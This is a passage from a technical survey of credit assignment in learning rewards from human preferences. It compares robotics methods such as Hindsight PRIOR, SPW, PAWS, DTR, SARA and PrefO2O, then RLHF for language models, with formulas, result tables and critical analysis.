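The differences are 0.6, −1.8 and 1.2, so the extra loss is (0.36 + 3.24 + 1.44) / 3, or 1.68. Training lowers it by moving reward from the first and third steps to the second. The targets add up to the same total as the predictions, so in principle the division of reward among steps can change without changing which segment the model scores higher.

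Hindsight PRIOR gives a step with a high weight a larger reward, whereas Preference Transformer makes that step's reward count for more in the segment's score. Hindsight PRIOR still scores a segment by adding up its rewards, so the agent collects the same total that predicts people's choices. This rules out the reversal that can happen when Preference Transformer drops its weights.

One weakness of the method is that every target has the same sign as the total. If a fine leap and a bad fall in the same segment both get a lot of attention, the loss pulls both rewards in the same direction. The targets also depend on the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons between equally long segments don't determine. Subtracting 2 from every reward in the example leaves the predicted preferences between such segments unchanged, but the total becomes −2 and the targets become −0.2, −1.4 and −0.4,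 so the middle step goes from the highest target to the lowest.

### Faster learning from scripted labels

Verma and Metcalf compared Hindsight PRIOR with PEBBLE and three of its extensions on six Meta-World tasks and three from the DeepMind Control Suite. They ran each method five times per task, with a scripted labeller that always chose the segment with the higher true return.

| | Hindsight PRIOR | PEBBLE | SURF | RUNE | Meta-Reward-Net |
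|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (success) | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| DeepMind Control (return) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The researchers calculated the score of 0.66 by dividing the agent's success or return at each point in training by that of a SAC agent trained on the true reward, then averaging over the whole of training. Both faster learning and a better final policy raise the score, so 0.66 does not mean that the trained agent succeeds 66% of the time. On Door Open, Hindsight PRIOR reached 100% success after about 350,000 steps, while the other methods needed about 550,000. New labels arrived every 5,000 steps, so learning sooner also meant using fewer labels. On Window Open, Hindsight PRIOR's final policy was also better, with 100% success against 80%.

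Hindsight PRIOR's gains over PEBBLE were uneven. They were large on Cheetah Run (0.51 against 0.33) and Sweep Into (0.69 against 0.51), but on Quadruped Walk PEBBLE scored 0.66 and Hindsight PRIOR 0.65. SURF did better than Hindsight PRIOR on Walker Walk (0.66 against 0.60). The experiments also still used a large number of comparisons for a human to label, up to 10,000 on Meta-World, which would take more than 13 hours at 750 an hour.

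The comparison does not include Preference Transformer. Verma and Metcalf write that nobody had extended it to online training, although Kim and colleagues had used it to train an agent online to do a double backflip.

### Is it the attention that helps?

To test whether the extra loss helps only by smoothing the rewards, Verma and Metcalf replaced the attention weights with equal ones, so that each step's target was the segment's average reward. This version did about as well as PEBBLE or slightly better, but clearly worse than Hindsight PRIOR, so it matters which steps get more weight.

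How much the weights differ seems to matter less. The researchers also tried rescaling the attention to lie between 0 and 1 and then applying a softmax, which they expected to exaggerate the differences. This version performed about the same. But a softmax of numbers between 0 and 1 makes the largest weight at most e, or about 2.7, times the smallest, so this version flattened the differences if the original attention was more uneven than that. In any case, the method worked with weights that differed by less than a factor of three.

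Part of Hindsight PRIOR's gain comes from using information about how the environment behaves. The paper also tests PEBBLE with a different extra loss, which trains the reward network to represent two states similarly if they have similar rewards and lead to similar next states. This helped a little, but less than the attention-based loss did.

Hindsight PRIOR also tolerated wrong labels well. On Window Open, it beat PEBBLE when 10%, 20% or 40% of the labels were wrong, and with 20% wrong it beat PEBBLE trained on perfect labels. Taking the weights from outside the labels helps because a wrong label can distort the predicted return but not the world model's attention. In Preference Transformer, a wrong label distorts both the rewards and the weights.

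Finally, the researchers made λ so large that the comparisons hardly counted, and the agent learned nothing. They conclude that the attention marks notable moments but does not specify the task. That is surely true, but the result would have been the same however good the attention was. Rewards of zero everywhere satisfy the extra loss perfectly, as does any multiple of the attention weights, including a negative one, so only the comparisons can determine which behaviour is good.

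### Do people care about what helps prediction?

Only a handful of examples show the world model picking out the right moments. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the character has to leap from a platform to a rope, and the network attended to the point where the character took off. Verma and Metcalf report that the network's attention also overlapped with important moments on Meta-World. There were no human labellers, so the network's attention could not be checked against the moments that people said had decided their choices.

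The experiments show that the world model's attention helps a reward network recover a hand-written reward from fewer labels. They provide no evidence that this attention matches human attention, because the scripted labeller adds up the true rewards without giving any moment extra weight.

The moments that help predict what happens next probably won't always be the ones that matter to a person. Someone may reject a clip because a robot arm passed too close to a person's face, although that moment doesn't help predict where the arm goes next. A moment can also be useful for prediction without mattering to the person judging the clip. In most of these simulated tasks, the current state and action are enough to predict the next state, so an ideal world model could ignore everything before the last step. Verma and Metcalf found that their network does attend to earlier steps, but if it doesn't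 need them for its predictions, it is unclear why their attention weights should measure importance. They name the assumption that attention reflects importance as the method's main limitation, and add that different people may find different moments important.

A more direct method is to ask the labeller what mattered. In *Tell me why* (Karalus, 2024), people choose the better of two trajectories and also mark the steps that mattered most to their choice. This sped up learning in simulations, where a program did the marking. *PREDILECT* (2024) lets people explain their choice in words, and a language model turns the explanation into highlighted parts of the segment. In its simulated tests, a script highlighted a feature such as the simulated cheetah's speed whenever it crossed a threshold. Both methods make each answer more informative but take more of the labeller's time, which most of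 these systems are meant to save.

*PRIMT* (2025) instead gets its feedback from large pretrained models, which it also uses to generate altered versions of completed trajectories. Its learned rewards tracked task progress more closely with this step than without it.

### SPW: weights from a demonstration

A world model knows nothing about the task, but a demonstration shows how to do it. Search-Based Preference Weighting, or SPW, gives a step more weight the more it resembles something an expert did. For each step of a labelled segment, the program searches the demonstration for the most similar state and action and records the distance dₜ. It then turns the distances into weights with a softmax:

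$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\tau}}{\sum_{u=1}^{H} e^{-d_u/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ sets how uneven the weights are. For a segment with three steps at distances of 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0 from the demonstration, a τ of 0.7 gives weights of about 0.75, 0.24 and 0.01. As τ increases, the weights approach one third each.

SPW scores a segment by the weighted sum of its rewards, as Preference Transformer does, and puts the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. But SPW fixes the weights before training, and its reward model can be a small Markovian network. Training changes rewards most at the steps that look like the expert's. The agent trains on the reward model's unweighted outputs, so the weights affect the agent only through what the reward model has learned. Like Preference Transformer, SPW can therefore predict that people prefer one segment and still give the agent more reward for the other.

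Similarity to an expert demonstration is an odd measure of a step's importance. If a person rejects a segment because the robot dropped the lid, the drop gets hardly any weight, since it looks nothing like the demonstration. A demonstration also includes routine movements, such as reaching towards the box, and a step that closely matches one of these gets as much weight as a step that matches the decisive moment equally closely.

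The softmax compares each step only with others in the same segment. Distances of 5.0, 5.8 and 7.8 produce the same weights as 0.2, 1.0 and 3.0, because the gaps between them are the same. Even in a segment where the robot never acts like the expert, the step closest to the expert's behavior gets most of the weight.

### Results with 100 and 200 labels

Gao and colleagues tested SPW on eight Meta-World tasks, using recordings that Choi and colleagues had collected from partly trained agents. Every method in the comparison trained its agent offline with IQL. SPW also received one demonstration from an agent trained with SAC. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over five runs, first with 100 labels and then with 200.

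| Task | Markovian | Preference Transformer | LiRE | SPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg Unplug Side | 33 / 28 | 32 / 32 | 35 / 40 | 45 / 63 |
| Box Close | 2 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 17 / 26 | 47 / 41 |
| Sweep | 40 / 23 | 0 / 0 | 46 / 28 | 50 / 75 |
| Sweep Into | 32 / 25 | 46 / 54 | 55 / 56 | 58 / 64 |
| Handle Pull Side | 30 / 27 | 22 / 25 | 61 / 65 | 53 / 59 |
| Dial Turn | 34 / 44 | 26 / 43 | 45 / 50 | 46 / 48 |
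| Drawer Open | 92 / 95 | 72 / 83 | 80 / 90 | 99 / 100 |
| Lever Pull | 98 / 95 | 76 / 73 | 95 / 93 | 98 / 98 |
| Average | 45 / 42 | 34 / 39 | 54 / 56 | 62 / 69 |

LiRE (Choi et al.) uses binary search to place each new segment in a ranked list, so a few answers imply many more comparisons. It also replaces the exponentials in the preference formula with each segment's total reward, giving R₁ / (R₁ + R₂), which widens the gaps between high rewards.

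SPW has the best average, and its lead over the Markovian model is too large to be chance. The individual results are much less certain, since the standard deviations between runs were often 10 to 15 points. On Box Close, SPW did slightly worse with 200 labels than with 100, and so did the Markovian model on average. LiRE uses no importance weights, but it beat SPW on Handle Pull Side and its average was well above the Markovian model's, so making better use of each answer can produce part of the same gain.

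Preference Transformer scored well below the Markovian model and never succeeded at Sweep. But the ranking differs in other tests. Choi and colleagues, whose experiments include six of these tasks, found that both models averaged about 40% with 500 labels, and that Preference Transformer fell behind only with 1,000, at 39% to 44%. On different Meta-World recordings, Taranovic and colleagues found it slightly ahead of a plain per-step model, at 74% to 71% with 500 labels. Together, these results suggest that Preference Transformer has no reliable advantage on Meta-World with scripted labels.

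Even the plain model's scores vary widely between laboratories. On Lever Pull, it succeeded 98% of the time with 100 labels in one team's experiments but 51% of the time with 500 labels in the other's, though both teams used recordings from the same source. Details such as tuning can evidently matter as much as the differences between methods.

### How much comes from the demonstration?

SPW needs a demonstration, unlike the methods in the table. This weakens one of the main reasons for using comparisons, which is that people can judge behaviour they can't perform. A demonstration is easy to provide for a robot arm that an operator can steer, but much harder for a six-jointed walker. The demonstration in these tests also came from an agent trained on the task's hand-written reward, so it gave SPW some indirect information about the reward it was meant to recover.

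The demonstration was not enough on its own. Imitating it directly succeeded 72% of the time on Drawer Open but only 7% on Sweep Into. Rewarding an agent for staying close to the demonstration succeeded 54% of the time on Sweep but almost never on Box Close, Drawer Open or Lever Pull.

Gao and colleagues also gave the same demonstration to three other methods that learn from comparisons. One began by imitating the expert, as Ibarz and colleagues had done on Atari. Another began by training its reward model on closeness to the demonstration. The third, based on an earlier method called D-REX, added automatic comparisons in which the demonstration always beat an ordinary recording. With 100 labels, they averaged 42%, 30% and 47%, against 45% for the Markovian model with no demonstration. These results are the strongest evidence for SPW because they show that the benefit comes from using the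 demonstration to set weights, not just from having one.

Varying the temperature τ supports this. With 200 labels, SPW did best at τ = 0.7 and clearly worse at infinite τ, which gives every step the same weight. But equal weights also remove all the information in the demonstration, so the result supports SPW's weights, not importance weights in general.

The team then combined SPW's weights with Hindsight PRIOR's extra loss. On three tasks with 200 labels, this version averaged 36%, compared with 61% for SPW and 32% for the plain Markovian model. Gao and colleagues suggest that the extra loss conflicts with the loss on the comparisons. This can happen because the same step may have a high weight in one segment and a low one in another, and a Markovian reward can't match both targets. SPW avoids this problem by multiplying the same reward by a different weight in each segment. The test doesn't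 show which full system is better, because the original Hindsight PRIOR takes its weights from a world model and trains online.

Combining SPW with LiRE gave worse results than either method alone. The researchers think this is because LiRE's formula doesn't limit the gap between rewards enough for the weights to work properly.

### Did the rewards go to the right steps?

Gao and colleagues also compared the learned rewards with the true reward in example segments from Box Close and Dial Turn. SPW's rewards rose and fell with the true reward, while the Markovian model's stayed almost flat.

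The SPW paper then compared the distributions of learned and true rewards on Peg Unplug Side. On a scale from 0 to 1, more than 40% of steps have a true reward below 0.05, and only a few have a high reward. SPW reproduced this pattern fairly well, though it gave high rewards to too many steps. The Markovian model put most steps between 0.4 and 0.5. The KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is 0 if they match, was 0.48 for SPW and 4.46 for the Markovian model.

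These numbers depend only on how often each reward occurs, so they don't show whether the rewards fall on the right steps. Shuffling SPW's rewards so that every one landed on the wrong step would leave the divergence at 0.48. The example segments do show where the rewards fall, but there are only a few. Correlating predicted and true rewards step by step over the whole dataset would be a better test.

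SPW also did well with labels from real people. Experienced annotators made 200 comparisons for each of two tasks. With these labels, SPW succeeded 70% of the time on Sweep Into and 56% on Box Close, compared with 39% and 19% for Preference Transformer and 40% and 2% for the version of D-REX. Gao and colleagues suggest that people's choices depend on a few key moments and that SPW finds them. But SPW had also beaten both methods on these tasks with 200 scripted labels, which came from a sum over all the moments, so its advantage may come from better information about the task.

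## PAWS (2026): using the learned model on whole segments

Hindsight PRIOR and SPW use extra information to make each step's reward more accurate. In PAWS (Preference Learning with Advantage-Weighted Segments), Taranovic and colleagues instead score whole segments, which are what people compare, and train the policy on those scores rather than on the values of single steps.

### Trained on segments, used on steps

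A comparison constrains only a segment's total reward, so per-step rewards of (3, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) fit a label equally well. Most methods still train the agent on the model's reward for each step, so the agent depends on values that the labels don't determine. Taranovic and colleagues argue that this mismatch between how the model is trained and how it is used causes much of the credit assignment problem, and that the lack of single-step labels is only part of the cause. If they are right, developers can avoid much of the problem without collecting more labels.

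PAWS describes the mismatch as a distribution shift, meaning that the model receives different inputs in use than in training. This description fits a transformer, which learns to process a whole segment together. It fits a plain network less well, because a plain network handles one step at a time in both training and use. However, training constrains only the sum of the plain network's outputs, so errors on individual steps can cancel out.

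Step rewards can still be useful despite this mismatch. Ren and Xie prove that an algorithm can learn a reward for every step from comparisons of whole trajectories and still find a near-optimal policy, provided the recordings cover the situations a good policy would encounter. To guard against wrong step rewards, their algorithm is pessimistic, choosing rewards that fit the labels but make the current policy score poorly compared with the recorded behaviour.

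### Imitating the best segments

PAWS first trains a network to predict which of two segments people prefer, by adding up its outputs over each segment and applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the sums. Taranovic and colleagues treat each output as an advantage, following Knox and colleagues, but use the usual loss. They tried a plain network and a transformer that reads the whole segment before giving a value to each step.

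If A(σ) is the sum of the outputs over segment σ, the segment's weight is

$$w(\sigma) = e^{A(\sigma)/\lambda}$$

The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, with each action counting in proportion to the weight of its segment. Training maximises

$$\sum_{\sigma} w(\sigma) \sum_{t} \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Like PAWS, IQL imitates some actions more strongly than others, but it weights each action separately, while PAWS gives all 64 actions in a segment the same weight. Unlike IQL, PAWS has no Q-function.

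The exponential comes from a limit on how far the policy may move away from the recordings. Without this limit, a program that chose segments to maximize the average score would pick only the top-scoring segment, even if that score were a mistake. PAWS therefore requires the KL divergence between the new mix of segments and the mix in the data to stay below a bound, ε. The mix with the highest average score under this constraint multiplies each segment's original frequency by w(σ), and a tighter bound means a larger λ.

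A good value for ε is hard to guess, because it depends on the size of the dataset and the number of action dimensions. Taranovic and colleagues choose an effective sample size instead:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

Here pᵢ is segment i's share of the total weight. The effective sample size equals the number of segments if all the weights are the same, and approaches 1 if one segment has nearly all the weight. For example, take four segments with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3:

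| λ | Share of the total weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21%, 24%, 26%, 29% | 3.95 |
| 1 | 3%, 9%, 24%, 64% | 2.09 |
| 0.3 | <1%, <1%, 3%, 96% | 1.07 |

The policy imitates good and bad segments almost equally when λ is 10, but learns from little more than one segment when λ is 0.3. The program searches for the λ that gives the chosen effective sample size, which was 10% of the data on Meta-World and 30% on the walking and running tasks.

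The best percentage depends on how much data there is. In tests on three Meta-World tasks, 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a much larger percentage worked best with 50. The main Meta-World experiments used 10% for both, so PAWS could probably have done better with 50 comparisons. The researchers suggest fixing the number of effective samples instead of the percentage.

### Results with 50 and 500 comparisons

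For each of ten Meta-World tasks, the team trained a policy with SAC and saved it at four stages, from poor to expert. Each version supplied a quarter of the recordings. On Door Open, for example, the four versions succeeded 2%, 41%, 83% and 100% of the time. A script labelled pairs of segments according to how likely the expert version was to take the recorded actions.

The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the ten tasks and ten runs per task. These are peak results after smoothing, so they slightly overstate every method's performance.

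| Method | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 46 | 57 |
| Inverse Preference Learning | 46 | 60 |
| Contrastive Preference Learning | 43 | 68 |
| Learned advantage with IQL | 49 | 71 |
| Preference Transformer | 50 | 74 |
| PAWS, transformer | 52 | 78 |
| PAWS, plain network | 51 | 78 |

With 500 comparisons, PAWS led Preference Transformer by about five points. Much of that lead came from a few tasks, such as Door Open (96% and 98% for the two versions of PAWS, against 87%) and Lever Pull (58% and 55%, against 47%). Contrastive Preference Learning did best on Button Press and Drawer Open. With 50 comparisons, PAWS was only one or two points ahead of Preference Transformer on average, and on Drawer Open both versions did worse than plain imitation.

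The agents had no recordings beyond the compared segments. This setting is unusual for Preference Transformer, because Kim and colleagues used their reward model to label a much larger dataset. DPPO, which also relies on a large unlabelled dataset, succeeded at most 35% of the time on any task. Because the agents learned only from the compared segments, 500 comparisons gave them more behaviour to learn from as well as more labels, which probably explains why plain imitation improved from 46% to 57%.

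PAWS also did well on four walking and running tasks. With 500 comparisons, its plain-network version had the highest return on Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, and its transformer version had the highest on Half-Cheetah. The paper says that both versions beat every other method on all four tasks with both 50 and 500 comparisons, but its table has exceptions. For example, with 50 comparisons on Half-Cheetah, the plain network's return was 810 and imitation's was 1,019. These tasks are a better test than D4RL's usual Hopper and Walker2D recordings because every run lasted 250 steps even if the robot fell, so the length of a run didn't indicate its quality.

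### Segment weights against step weights

To test their main argument, Taranovic and colleagues trained policies with the same kinds of network but weighted each action by the value of its own step. These are the success rates over the ten Meta-World tasks:

| Network and comparisons | Segment weights | Step weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network, 50 | 51 | 40 |
| Transformer, 50 | 52 | 44 |
| Plain network, 500 | 78 | 67 |
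| Transformer, 500 | 78 | 63 |

Using whole segments added between 8 and 15 points. Changing the network made a difference of at most four points with step weights and almost none with segment weights. PAWS concludes that matching how the model is trained to how it is used matters more than architecture, and the evidence is strong for these two networks. PAWS also says that the benefit is especially large with few labels, but the transformer gained less with 50 comparisons (8 points) than with 500 (15 points).

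The result does not mean that every method using step values has the same handicap. Preference Transformer also gives the agent one reward per step, without the importance weights that helped explain people's choices, yet it scored 74, well above both step-weighted policies. This is possibly because IQL's Q-function adds up rewards over many future steps, so some errors cancel.

The paper also ranked the actions within each segment by how likely the expert was to take them, and compared this ranking with the trained policy's. The average rank correlation was 0.22 for segment weights and 0.05 for step weights, so even with segment weights, the policy's ranking agreed only weakly with the expert's.

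### How long should a segment be?

In another experiment, the team trained the transformer once on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, then cut the segments into shorter pieces only for training the policy. Success fell from 78% with the full 64 steps to 76% with 32, 70% with 16 and 64% with 8. The labels and the learned values were the same in each case, so the drop must come from how policy training used them.

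The PAWS paper also varied the length of the compared segments. Step weights did much worse as soon as segments were longer than one step, with most of the drop by about 16 steps, while PAWS stayed fairly stable. With one-step segments, the two methods are identical and both did well. But the paper used more comparisons for shorter segments, with 10,000 for 64-step segments and 20,000 for 32-step ones, to keep the amount of labelled behaviour roughly constant. By the same rule, one-step segments would need 640,000 comparisons. People couldn't supply that many, and they could judge very little from a single step anyway.

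Theory gives a reason to prefer short segments when collecting labels. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (2025) studies an agent that gets a yes-or-no judgement on each of m equal segments of a run. Its bounds on how much reward the agent loses while learning depend on

$$e^{H r_{\max} / 2m}$$

where H is the number of steps in the run and r_max is the largest possible reward. For a run of 100 steps with rewards of up to 1, this factor is about 148 with ten segments and 12 with twenty. If the feedback is each segment's exact total, using more segments hardly helps.

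Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, found that segments can be too short as well as too long. Their method trains a policy on segment comparisons without a reward model. It collects several judgements of each pair and uses the share of votes to estimate the gap between the two returns. To work out what this gap implies for a changed policy, it multiplies the probability ratios from every step. If the new policy makes each action 10% more likely, the product is about 2.6 over 10 steps but 446 over 64, so estimates from long segments can become very unstable. Short segments have a different problem, because Assmus and colleagues assume that people also judge what the agent is likely to do after the segment ends, and errors in that guess matter more when the segment is short.

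PAWS doesn't multiply ratios in this way, so it can use longer segments. However, its experiments only used segments of up to 64 steps, so they don't show what would happen with several hundred.

### Ten outside labellers

For Button Press and Door Open, ten people who were not authors of the paper each compared 50 pairs of videos per task. They watched the two videos side by side and had to choose one. The team trained a separate agent on each person's answers, so the spread between runs includes differences between people, unlike in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

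On Door Open, PAWS succeeded 86% of the time with the plain network and 82% with the transformer, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer, 74% for imitation and 56% for Contrastive Preference Learning. The results on Button Press were much closer, at 56% and 57% for PAWS, 55% for Preference Transformer and 45% for imitation.

The researchers used two corrections, one stricter than the other, to account for the number of comparisons between methods in their significance tests. On Door Open, PAWS with the plain network was significantly better than every other method under the looser correction, and than every method except Preference Transformer under the stricter one. On Button Press, PAWS was significantly better only than imitation. The study is small, but it used outside labellers, and its ranking of the methods broadly agrees with the scripted results.

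### Why steady recordings help

The recordings suit PAWS very well because every segment came from a single policy. A segment by the expert was likely to be good throughout, and one by the weakest policy was likely to be bad throughout. PAWS then only has to identify which segments came from a good policy, and adding up many noisy step values makes this easier.

Suppose a good policy's steps deserve scores 0.1 higher than a bad one's, but each learned score has an independent error of about 1, ten times the difference. Over 64 steps, the difference grows to 6.4, while the combined error grows only to about √64, or 8. This averaging could explain much of segment weights' advantage, including why shorter pieces did worse, even if the model made the same errors in training and in use.

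PAWS would help much less if good and bad actions were mixed within a segment. Taranovic and colleagues expect step weights would probably work better if the mistakes were independent noise added to an expert's actions, as in the data some earlier papers used. They argue that steady differences in quality are more realistic, for example when operators of varying skill steer a robot. But a skilled operator can still make a mistake in an otherwise good attempt. PAWS would then either copy the mistake with the rest of the segment or, if the segment's score fell far enough, ignore the good actions around it.

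PAWS acknowledges this limitation and suggests learning a separate weight for each step, perhaps with attention. That would again mean estimating which moments mattered, but this time the weights would directly affect what the policy learns.

The scripted labels suited PAWS too. They came from the expert's action probabilities, which correspond to advantages in the version of reinforcement learning that SAC uses. PAWS and Contrastive Preference Learning assume that people judge by advantage, while Preference Transformer does not. The script also gave no extra weight to remarkable moments, so Preference Transformer had no such pattern to learn with its importance weights.

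### DTR: good steps in bad combinations

*In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* introduces DTR, which keeps step rewards but limits the harm they can cause. It mainly addresses stitching, in which an agent joins the beginning of one recorded trajectory to the end of another. Stitching is one of Q-learning's main strengths, but overestimated step rewards can make a bad combination look good.

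The paper illustrates this with a small map. An agent starts at A or B, passes through C or D and finishes at E or F. The recordings contain four of the possible routes, and people have compared some of them:

| Route | Recorded? | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–C–E | Yes | 4 | 4 |
| A–D–F | Yes | 2 | 3 |
| B–D–E | Yes | 4.5 | 5 |
| B–D–F | Yes | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A–D–E | No | 3 | 4.5 |

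The learned rewards rank all four recorded routes correctly, so they agree with every comparison. But the learned reward for the step from D to E is 3, while the true reward is 2. Starting from A, a Q-learning agent will therefore choose the unrecorded route through D, although the recorded route through C is better.

DTR trains its policy partly as a Decision Transformer, a network that predicts the next action from recent behaviour and the return still to come. When given a high target return, this kind of policy tends to follow recorded trajectories that achieved one, which from A means going through C. DTR also trains a Q-function, whose influence on the policy starts at zero and gradually increases, so the agent begins to stitch only after it has learned to follow good recordings.

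On nine D4RL datasets with labels from crowd workers, DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method and 73.3 for an ordinary reward model with IQL. A simpler combination of a Decision Transformer and a Q-function scored 78.3, so about half of the gain over IQL came from combining the two. The rest came from gradually increasing the Q-function's influence and from rescaling each reward network's outputs before averaging them, a step Christiano and colleagues had already used in 2017. Three of the nine datasets are medium-expert, where good scores are weak evidence about the reward. On six robotic-hand datasets, DTR averaged 49 and IQL averaged 38.

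PAWS should be less prone to bad stitching, because it only imitates recorded segments and has no Q-function to overvalue a new combination. But this also limits how far it can improve on its recordings. If no recording contains a good route from start to finish, stitching may be the only way to find one.

### SARA: similarity to preferred behaviour

Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, were more concerned about wrong labels. Their method, SARA, splits up the compared pairs and puts all the winners in one set and all the losers in another. Transformers learn to summarise each set as a list of numbers, so that summaries of winners resemble one another and differ from summaries of losers. The reward at step t is the cosine similarity between a summary of the agent's behaviour up to that step, zₜ, and a summary of all the preferred clips, z*:

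$$r_t = \frac{z_t \cdot z^*}{\lVert z_t \rVert \, \lVert z^* \rVert}$$

The similarity is close to 1 if the two summaries point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. As in PAWS, the reward comes from a stretch of behaviour instead of a single step. One mislabelled clip has little effect as long as most clips in the preferred set are good.

The researchers took existing human labels and reversed some of them. On Hopper medium-replay, SARA scored 85 with the original labels and 83 with 20% reversed, while Preference Transformer's score fell from 74 to 50. Over six datasets and four error rates, SARA averaged 5.5 points more than Preference Transformer and scored higher in 16 of the 24 comparisons. The paper reports this advantage as statistically significant, but its test counts the same dataset at four error rates as four separate results, which probably overstates the certainty.

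SARA's rewards also matched the true step rewards better. On Walker2D medium-replay with the original labels, the correlation was 0.73 for SARA and 0.34 for Preference Transformer. But better rewards did not always produce better agents. On Hopper medium-expert, Preference Transformer's rewards had a correlation of −0.09, yet its agent scored 90 and SARA's scored 80. This is another sign that the medium-expert datasets are a poor test of reward learning.

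Splitting up the pairs discards information, because the better of two bad falls goes into the preferred set just as the better of two excellent runs does. Rajaram and colleagues show that the network can learn to treat such bad clips as outliers, but they don't recommend SARA as a replacement for the Bradley-Terry model when labels are accurate.

PAWS also leaves out AntMaze because of what it calls a critical bug, which An and colleagues had noted. If the bug also affected Kim and colleagues' experiments, it weakens the best evidence for Preference Transformer.

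### PrefO2O: scoring the latest segment

Even a model that scores whole segments can supply a reward at every step, if the program always gives it the most recent segment. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, do this with a sliding window:

$$r_t = \hat R(\text{the last } H \text{ steps})$$

Here R̂ is the learned score and H is the length of the training segments. Preference Transformer uses a similar window but takes only the reward of the window's last step. PrefO2O uses the score of the whole window, so the model is always used to score whole segments, as it was in training.

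The extended version of the DTR paper shows what can go wrong without a sliding window. The researchers trained Preference Transformer on 200-step segments, then needed rewards for runs of up to 1,000 steps. A whole run would have included positions that were absent from training, so they cut long runs into separate 200-step pieces. In one 712-step Hopper run, the rewards followed a 200-step cycle for most of the run and hardly changed when the robot landed or fell, while a plain network's rewards tracked these events well. Part of this failure comes from cutting up the runs, which Kim and colleagues did not do.

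A drawback of the sliding window is that a stumble stays in it for H steps, so it can lower the next H rewards, including those for a perfect recovery. If the score were a plain sum, each step would count in H windows, and the total over a long run would be about H times the ordinary return. The agent would still prefer the same long runs, but it would be harder to tell which action had caused the drop.

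Wang and colleagues removed six parts of their system one at a time, but not the window, so its effect is unknown. Their main aim was to teach a robot new tasks without new labels. PrefO2O learns from 100 human comparisons on each of a few related tasks, then predicts preferences on a new task. On a real robot arm, the resulting policies stacked cubes in seven of ten attempts and moved an object into a container in six of ten.

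## Language models: spreading one score over many tokens

Scoring whole stretches of behaviour, as PAWS and PrefO2O do, is still unusual in robotics, but language model developers have done it from the start. A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token is an action, the finished response is the trajectory, and people compare complete responses.

### From clips to text

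Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the 2017 method to GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million weights. Labellers read the beginning of a text and picked the best of four continuations, so they had to read the beginning only once for four options. The preference model is the Bradley-Terry formula extended to four scores:

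$$P(b \text{ is best}) = \frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2} + e^{r_3} + e^{r_4}}$$

After 5,000 of these choices, GPT-2 could continue stories in a more positive or a more descriptive style. People preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for the positive style and 86% for the descriptive one. Summaries took 60,000 choices, and the model mostly learned to copy whole sentences and skip the irrelevant opening. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copying is an easy way to be accurate. Collecting new labels during training helped here too. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the model trained this way 71% of the time over one trained only on labels for the original model's output.

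The labels were noisy. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with each other on about 60% of the four-way choices and with their contractors on only 38% to 46%, where guessing would give 25%. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore trained their labellers closely, answered their questions in a chat room and returned to comparing pairs. The labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. Using about 65,000 comparisons, they trained a model with 1.3 billion weights whose summaries people preferred to the human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries.

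*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method from summaries to requests of all kinds. Labellers ranked several responses to each request. People preferred the responses of the resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion.

### One score at the end

Kim and colleagues had to argue that a reward model for robotics should take account of earlier steps. This was never much in doubt for text, because a language model's state is the prompt plus everything written so far. A reward can therefore depend on the whole response and still be Markovian, without the hidden state that Early and colleagues added. The reward model also has to process language, so developers start from a trained language model, which is a transformer, and add a layer that outputs a single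 number.

The program takes that number once, after the last token, as the score r(x, y) of response y to prompt x. These scores replace the summed rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, so tokens need not count equally. The model can learn from the labels how much one false claim should lower the score of an otherwise excellent answer. It also scores whole responses both in training and in use, whereas PAWS needed a special design to give a robot's reward model the same task in both.

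The language model then trains on these rewards, where T is the last token:

$$R_t = -\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first term penalises the policy π for drifting from the original model, π_ref. This keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of responses people compared. The term applies to every token but carries no information about which tokens people liked.

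The reinforcement learning algorithm, rather than the reward model, now has to solve the credit assignment problem. If a 200-token answer scores 3, the algorithm has to work out which of the 200 token choices deserve the credit. The algorithm is usually PPO, which uses a value function, a network that predicts the final score from the text so far. If the prediction rises from 1 to 2 over a sentence, the tokens in that sentence get credit for the rise. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these predictions are poor early in training. Nearly every token's update then has the same sign, whether or not the token helped.

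In *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and controlled their length, from 20 to 160 tokens. As length increased, training with a single final reward became less stable, and the model often lost a good policy it had already learned. Dividing the same score equally among all the tokens kept training stable at every length, even though an equal split doesn't identify which tokens mattered.

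### Attention Based Credit

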